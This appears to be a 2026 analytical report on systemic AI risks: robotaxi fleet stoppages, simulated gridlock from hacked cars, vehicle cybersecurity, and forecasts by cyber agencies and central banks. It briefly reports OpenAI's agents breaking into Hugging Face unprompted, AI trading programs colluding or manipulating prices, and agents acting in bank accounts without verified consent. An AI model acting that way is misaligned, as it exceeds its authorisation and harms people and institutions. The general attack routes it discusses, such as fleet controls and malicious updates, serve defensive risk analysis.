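Waymo's later troubles more closely resemble the scenario Thomas imagines, in which identical cars across a continent misread the same situation. In May 2026 the company suspended service in six American cities after its cars drove onto flooded roads (Semafor, 2026, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*). One car in Atlanta stopped in water almost up to its headlights. On 18 November Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

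Cars running the same software evidently can share a weakness. But floods reach cities at different times, which gives an operator time to suspend the service before most of its cars encounter one. A faulty software update would leave less time, because the error could reach every car overnight. Companies can reduce that risk by updating a small number of cars first.

Fixing one failure may not prevent the next. After Waymo changed its software to handle power cuts, its cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. The mayor then asked California for statewide standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

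### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

The clearest case of many driverless vehicles stopping at once occurred in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 taxis run by the technology company Baidu halted in traffic. Some passengers stayed in the cars for almost two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. They could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into moving traffic. Drivers ran into the backs of several stopped taxis. Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system failure".

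The cause remains disputed. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, attributes the stop to a lost connection with Baidu's servers, which triggered the cars' "minimal risk" procedure and made them halt where they were. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers had ordered the cars to stop in place so they could collect data. Baidu had not published the cause when part of the service returned that August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

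If losing the connection was enough to stop the cars, an attacker might be able to stop them by disrupting communications, without breaking into Baidu's systems or the cars. If engineers stopped the cars with a command, an attacker might be able to send it too, but would first have to get past whatever protects the engineers' access.

The share of the fleet that stopped is also uncertain. Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, puts Baidu's Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, while 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) gives about 400. One hundred cars would be about a tenth of the fleet by the first estimate and a quarter by the second. Either way, most of the fleet may have kept working, although nobody would have noticed a fault in a parked car.

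China's government stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (The Straits Times, *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*). It resumed issuing them in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). A draft national standard completed in June would require cars to handle a poor connection or the loss of remote help on their own.

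### How many stalled cars would freeze Manhattan?

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, simulated what would happen if hackers disabled a large number of cars at the same instant. One dead car blocks a single-lane road. On a two-lane road it takes two, close enough together that other drivers cannot weave between them. The researchers set that distance at 14 metres. If the dead cars are scattered at random:

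chance that the road is blocked = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(n−1) × (2 − s/L)^(n−1)]^((L × d)^n)

Here s is 14 metres, L is the length of the road, n is the number of lanes and d is the number of disabled cars per kilometre of each lane. A two-lane road one kilometre long with six disabled cars in each lane has 36 possible pairs, each with a 2.8% chance of blocking the road, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. With a third lane, three cars have to line up, and the chance falls to about 15%.

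Vivek and colleagues applied the formula to a map of Manhattan. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into separate pieces, and most places lost access to hospitals and fire stations. That density is about 10% of the cars that would fit bumper to bumper, or 30% of those present in moderate traffic. Above 20 per kilometre, almost every road was blocked. Manhattan has roughly 800 kilometres of streets, so at an average of two and a half lanes, 13 per kilometre of lane comes to about 26,000 cars.

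No driverless fleet on American roads is large enough to come near the critical density. If all of Waymo's 800 Bay Area cars had stopped inside San Francisco, they would have averaged less than a quarter of a car per kilometre of lane, about a fiftieth of that density. There are many more ordinary connected cars. Each of the four largest makers accounted for around 10% of vehicles registered in New York State, and the researchers estimated that disabling one maker's cars at rush hour would be more than 40% likely to cause citywide disruption.

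This estimate assumes that an attacker can reach every car a company has made. A follow-up, *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020), put the share of American vehicles with an internet connection at 20%. If the same share applied to a company whose cars make up 10% of traffic, an attack could reach only 2% of the cars on the road. However, new cars usually have a connection, so the assumption becomes more realistic as people scrap older cars.

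The simulation also places stalled cars at random and leaves out junctions, because randomly placed cars would seldom stop exactly in one. San Francisco's Waymos stopped at junctions because that was where they needed help. A car there can obstruct two streets, so each stalled car is more harmful than the model predicts, and 63 were enough to cause serious disruption. Vivek and colleagues also recognised that ordinary jams would form well below the critical density, the threshold at which no route through the city remains.

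The simulation assumes that cars stay where they stop, which exaggerates the attack's effects, at least after the first hour. Emergency workers can switch off a Waymo's driving system and move the car. But 500 crews taking 20 minutes per car would still need about 17 hours to clear 26,000 cars, and blocked roads would delay them further. Prevention looks easier. In the simulation, dividing a city's connected cars among 20 separate networks kept the chance of citywide fragmentation below 10% if a hacker broke into one of them.

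### Barriers to a mass takeover

An attacker who gets into a manufacturer's website still has to get past the gateway, which separates a car's internet connection from its driving controls. The flaws at Kia and Subaru gave access to functions that the makers had designed for remote use, and did not breach the gateway. The Jeep researchers did get from the entertainment system to the driving controls, so the protection a gateway gives depends on how well the maker has built it.

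Software updates could offer attackers a way around the gateway, because some of them change the driving controls. To prevent such attacks, manufacturers digitally sign updates with a secret key, and the car checks the signature before installation. An intruder who breaks into the server that distributes updates must then also obtain the key or get the company to sign the malicious software.

A digital signature on a software update does not protect a car from the manufacturer's mistakes. In October 2025, some Jeep Wrangler hybrids lost power while moving after a faulty update, which the manufacturer withdrew. A malicious employee, or an intruder with deep access to the company's systems, might be able to send a more harmful update.

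Differences between makers also limit the damage, because a method that works on one company's cars will often fail on another's. But some makers buy the same parts or software, and even separate systems can be insecure in the same way. Over two years, Curry and his colleagues found similar website flaws at Acura, Genesis, Honda, Hyundai, Infiniti, Toyota and others.

In most ordinary cars, the driver can still steer and brake without help from the maker's servers. A driverless car has to stop for safety, which in Wuhan left passengers in moving traffic. Programming the car to leave the traffic lane first would reduce this risk, but it would then have to keep driving for a while with a system that may no longer be reliable.

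### Software from a rival country

Governments worry that a manufacturer could attack its own vehicles if its home government ordered it to. In 2025 the Oslo transport operator Ruter tested an electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and concluded that the company's access for software updates could in theory let it stop the bus. Ruter had no evidence that Yutong had ever misused this access.

A US rule issued in January 2025 bars the sale of new passenger vehicles with certain connection or automated-driving software linked to China or Russia, starting with the 2027 model year. A similar ban on connection hardware starts with the 2030 model year. These restrictions make it harder for the Chinese and Russian governments to misuse a fleet, but they would not have prevented the flaws at South Korea's Kia and Japan's Subaru, or the failures at Waymo, which is American.

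### What AI would add

There is no public record of an attacker taking over the driving controls of many cars at once. The closest malicious cases are much simpler. In 2010 a former employee of a car dealer in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's login to disable more than 100 customers' cars. The dealer had fitted them with devices that could stop them from starting if the owner missed payments. In 2022 hackers used false orders to send dozens of human-driven Yandex taxis to the same address in Moscow, causing a traffic jam.

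Neither attack needed AI. AI would now most likely contribute by finding more flaws like those at Kia and Subaru, because AI models have become good at finding weaknesses in software, including websites. A group that once had time to study one carmaker could study ten, which would weaken the protection that comes from differences between carmakers. AI could also help an attacker impersonate an employee to obtain a login. It would not let the attacker forge a sound digital signature or use a flaw that only unlocks doors to do anything else.

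An intruder could cause disruption more directly through driverless fleets, because their operators already have ways to stop or redirect many cars. An intruder who gained access to those controls would not need to defeat the gateway in each car. For now the fleets are too small to freeze a large city as Vivek and colleagues describe, but if an operator had tens of thousands of cars in one city, an attack or a mistake could stop enough of them to do so.

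## Forecasts, surveys and official warnings

Security agencies and central banks learn things they cannot publish, such as break-ins that the victims have kept secret. Their warnings can therefore add to the evidence, but only when they draw on more than published tests and news reports. How much weight a warning deserves also depends on what the people giving it might gain from it.

### What Britain's cyber agency expected by 2027

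The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, uses classified material in its forecasts. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, it predicted that AI would almost certainly make intrusions more effective and efficient. British intelligence analysts use "almost certainly" for a probability of at least 95%. The NCSC expected attackers to improve their existing tactics and techniques, according to Intertek's *NCSC Assesses Impact of AI on Cyber Threats to 2027*. It thought AI was unlikely (a 25% to 35% chance on the same scale) to carry out an advanced attack from start to finish by 2027 without skilled people.

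The first prediction has held up well. In the Mexican water utility case, Dragos saw familiar techniques used at greater speed, but no new ones. The second prediction looks weaker. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps in the 2025 espionage campaign, but nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. It is debatable whether that break-in counts as an advanced attack, but it was closer to full automation than the NCSC had thought likely.

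NCSC analysts also said in January 2024 that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years. The agency handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. That count does not show how many involved AI, and attacks were already increasing, so the forecast was unlikely to be proved wrong.

*NCSC sounds warning over AI threat to critical national infrastructure* (Say, 2025) reported the agency's view that building AI into infrastructure gives attackers more to attack. The agency also predicted a "digital divide" between organisations that can keep up with AI-enabled threats and those that cannot. The French supermarkets would struggle to keep up even with attackers who don't use AI, because their refrigeration equipment is too old to update.

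The tone had changed by June 2026, when the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (the NCSC and its counterparts in the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The most obvious public reason is that Claude Mythos Preview had taken over AISI's simulated network in April, though the agencies may also know of attacks they have not disclosed.

### Breeden and Bailey

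Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, quoted the Five Eyes warning a week later at a European Central Bank (ECB) forum. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, named cyberattacks as her most immediate concern, ahead of the risks from AI trading. She wanted the authorities to assign a higher probability to several firms failing at once, and asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions in an emergency, as Ukrainian banks have prepared to do. Software fixes can also cause disruption, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024.

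Her remarks on trading were more tentative. She said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but this could change quickly. Her main concern about trading was herding, and the Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to study which features of an agent lead to it. The Bank may also consider a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. So far the Bank's evidence comes from simulations, like the ECB's experiment with fund investors.

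Andrew Bailey, Breeden's superior at the Bank, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In August he warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence across the financial system. Seers of Reuters reported that he also said many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. The letter was two pages long, according to *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026), so it had little room for evidence.

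These two judgements are not independent. Breeden works for Bailey, and her footnotes cite AISI's tests and METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. If those tests overstate what a model could do against alert defenders, her warning does too.

Regulators also have reasons to warn, since a warning looks wise if a crisis follows and few people remember it otherwise. In April 2026 the Bank had to defend itself against a parliamentary committee that accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Seers (2026) described Breeden's speech as a possible shift towards special rules for AI, after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough. A regulator that wants new rules has some interest in describing a large risk. But Breeden did say how little trading firms use autonomous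 agents, even though leaving this out would have made her case sound stronger.

### Agents in customers' accounts

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said on 16 November 2026 that large American banks had found AI agents trying to act in customers' accounts when the banks could not verify that the customers had authorised them. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) notes that he named no banks, gave no number of incidents and was speaking for himself. Some of the agents may have been used by thieves, and others by customers who had handed over their passwords.

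Barr's *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026) was his fourth speech entirely about AI in a year. He repeated his 2025 warning about herding and added that self-learning algorithms might manipulate prices. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he conceded, like Breeden, that firms did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously.

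Barr's more original worry was a bank run that unfolds in minutes. Customers' AI agents could detect signs of trouble, or merely a better interest rate elsewhere, and move the money at once. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits and $15 billion in cash, and agents controlling a fifth of the deposits react to the same signal. They would try to withdraw $20 billion before the bank could sell any assets. Deposit insurance calms frightened savers but would help less here, because an agent looking for a better rate has as much reason to move insured money as uninsured money. The bank could still delay large transfers, raise its own rate or borrow from the central bank. Barr wanted technical limits on agents and explicit consent for each action. These measures would also slow such a run, but much of an agent's appeal is that its owner need not approve everything.

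Itay Goldstein of the University of Pennsylvania told an ECB forum that trading programs can coordinate on prices that create a bubble and then a crash, and profit from both, according to Koranyi and Canepa. That would be much more dangerous than the collusion he and other economists simulated in a 2025 paper, in which the programs only held back from competing. But a rising price tempts other traders to sell, and a real manipulator would have to find enough buyers before the crash. Nobody has reported trading programs doing this in a real market.

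### Overvalued AI companies

Many warnings about AI and markets are about investors who have paid too much for AI companies, or lent them too much, rather than about AI trading. If these companies earned less than expected, share prices could collapse even if every AI model worked perfectly and people made every trade.

The worry extends beyond expensive shares to debt. According to the Reuters report *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026), companies had issued $680 billion of debt connected with advanced computing by October 2026, five times as much as in all of 2023. Barr expected the debt on the balance sheets of the seven largest AI companies to pass $800 billion by the end of the year. Their other obligations, such as data centre leases and guarantees of equipment's future value, exceeded $3 trillion.

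Adrian (2026), in a paper for the ECB forum, noted that chips may become obsolete within a few years, while some of the loans that paid for them last much longer. Barr also described circular financing. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion, though no money has come from outside the two companies. The arrangement lasts only if the developer eventually finds enough paying customers.

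Barr compared the AI boom with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s but was less worried about direct losses, because the debt behind the AI boom was still limited. Bailey was more concerned that investors were borrowing to buy shares at high prices, which could make a fall worse. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the ECB, saw a similar danger in withdrawals from funds that hold AI shares, according to EconoTimes.

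This danger is currently better documented than the danger from AI traders, because the debts appear in company accounts. Crashes of this kind are also much more familiar. Either disappointing financial results or a rogue model that embarrassed its developer could set one off.

### The survey behind the 87%

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November 2026 includes a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in which 87% of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system. The share was 50% that spring and 30% the previous autumn, the latter according to the WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025). But the latest survey had only 23 respondents, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026), so 87% means 20 people. The spring survey had 20 respondents, according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*.

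| Risk named | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 of 20 | 20 of 23 |
| Fall in the price of shares and other risky assets | 7 of 20 | 12 of 23 |
| Cyberattacks | 4 of 20 | 10 of 23 |

In two random samples of this size, chance alone would produce such a large rise in the AI figure only about 1% of the time. But these samples were not random, because the New York Fed's staff choose whom to ask from banks, brokers, investment funds and similar firms. These people know markets well, but many have money in AI companies or compete with those who do.

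The question measures which risks respondents have in mind, so a respondent can name AI as a "salient" risk while thinking it has a 2% chance of causing a crisis. The answers also combine different fears, including cyberattacks, complicated financing and a possible slowdown in AI companies' earnings. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* describes the main shift as growing worry about how companies pay for data centres. The 87% figure doesn't show how many respondents feared that AI traders would crash the market.

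The New York Fed asked its questions in September and October, just after Dario Amodei's essay and while OpenAI was pausing its training runs. Respondents may have learned something from those events or may only have been repeating the news.

### The August statement by industry

In August 2026 more than 100 companies warned in a joint statement that AI-enabled attacks would spread within months. Several of them sell defences against such attacks, and OpenAI was offering utilities protection at the time, so fear of AI hackers is good for their business. By November, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that NATO was using up to 300 billion tokens a month in their joint cybersecurity work.

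The statement could still be right. Security companies investigate break-ins and AI developers can see what people ask their models to do, so both may notice a change before anyone else. But nobody can check the forecast until "spread" is given a number. The attack on French refrigeration that October was widespread, but investigators found no evidence that it involved AI. A count of confirmed cases would be a better test, preferably from an organisation with no commercial interest in the result.

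### Worry about deepfakes

Public opinion is even weaker evidence of whether AI can swing an election. Sixty-one percent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the 2026 midterms, but they had no way of knowing whether this had happened, and researchers with access to advertising records could not tell either.

People's worry also seems to depend little on how much AI material they see. In September 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 57% of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread false information about the presidential candidates. Spending on AI-made adverts grew more than 3,000-fold between the two elections, while the share of people who were worried seems to have stayed about the same. The survey questions differed too much for an exact comparison, but worry should have changed more if it measured real harm.

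One possible reason is the third-person effect. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison argued in 1983 that people tend to think propaganda influences others more than it influences them. A voter may recognise an obvious fake and still worry that it will fool the neighbours. The 61% figure is useful evidence of distrust, but it cannot be used to estimate how many votes would change.

### Fast capabilities or slow institutions

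Most of the disagreement about the next two years is about what attackers lack. Those who expect rapid change think attackers mainly lack skill and labour, and that AI is making both easier to get. Breeden, for example, cited estimates in her speech that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 and about every four months by 2024. She suspected that it was now growing even faster.

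The choice of rate matters a great deal. Starting from tasks that take an expert 12 hours:

task length after two years = 12 hours × 2^(24 ÷ months per doubling)

The result is about 130 hours, or three working weeks, if the doubling time is seven months, and 768 hours, or 19 weeks, if it is four months. An AI that could do 19 weeks of expert work without help could prepare much of an attack that now takes a team. Breeden also noted that open-weight models may trail the best models by only four to eight months. Amodei's warning of an internet-wide botnet is the boldest version of this view that gives a date, and its predicted date falls between March and September 2027.

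Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reviewed the 2024 deepfakes, gave the best-known case for the other side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving a model, turning it into a useful product, and getting people to adopt that product widely. Each stage takes time, especially where mistakes can kill, because owners and regulators want proof that a system is safe. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because they first had to reorganise their buildings and work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large effects on society to take decades too.

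The essay makes a related argument that much of the defence against attacks lies outside the model, in mail filters, passwords and other protections. A model can write a persuasive e-mail, for example, but cannot make anyone open it. Defenders can also use AI, and earlier automated tools for finding software flaws helped them more than they helped attackers. The essay does not estimate the probability of a blackout or a crash within two years. Its reasoning implies more attempts and small incidents by late 2028, but few failures larger than earlier technology could have caused.

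So far the institutional view has been more accurate about markets, and the capability view more accurate about hacking. Breeden and Barr both warned about AI traders but acknowledged that firms rarely let them trade alone. Officials were surprised by how quickly models improved at hacking in the spring of 2026.

The institutional argument also has a weak point for grids and water systems. Slow institutions delay the adoption of AI, which protects a utility from errors by its own AI, but they also delay security updates. Attackers can use a new model without waiting for a regulator's approval. The capability argument is weak for a different reason, which is that attacks also depend on access to targets, such as 50 substations or half a million undecided voters, and that access does not double every four months.

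The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by over 30 countries, treats a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030. The experts were uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI, and found that people were using it for manipulation but not yet widely. This is probably the fairest reading of the evidence available when the report appeared in February 2026. But two months later Mythos Preview completed AISI's attack, so the report's judgement that AI could not yet carry out a long attack alone was soon out of date, at least for weakly defended networks.

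The disagreement should narrow by late 2028. If open-weight models keep trailing by four to eight months, attackers will get a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra between January and May 2027, and will have had at least 18 months to use it by late 2028. If utilities in several countries have by then suffered attacks like the French one, across many makes of equipment and with scripts that investigators can trace to AI, Breeden's side will have been right to hurry. If attackers have had such models for that long and damage has barely risen, Narayanan and Kapoor will have the better explanation.
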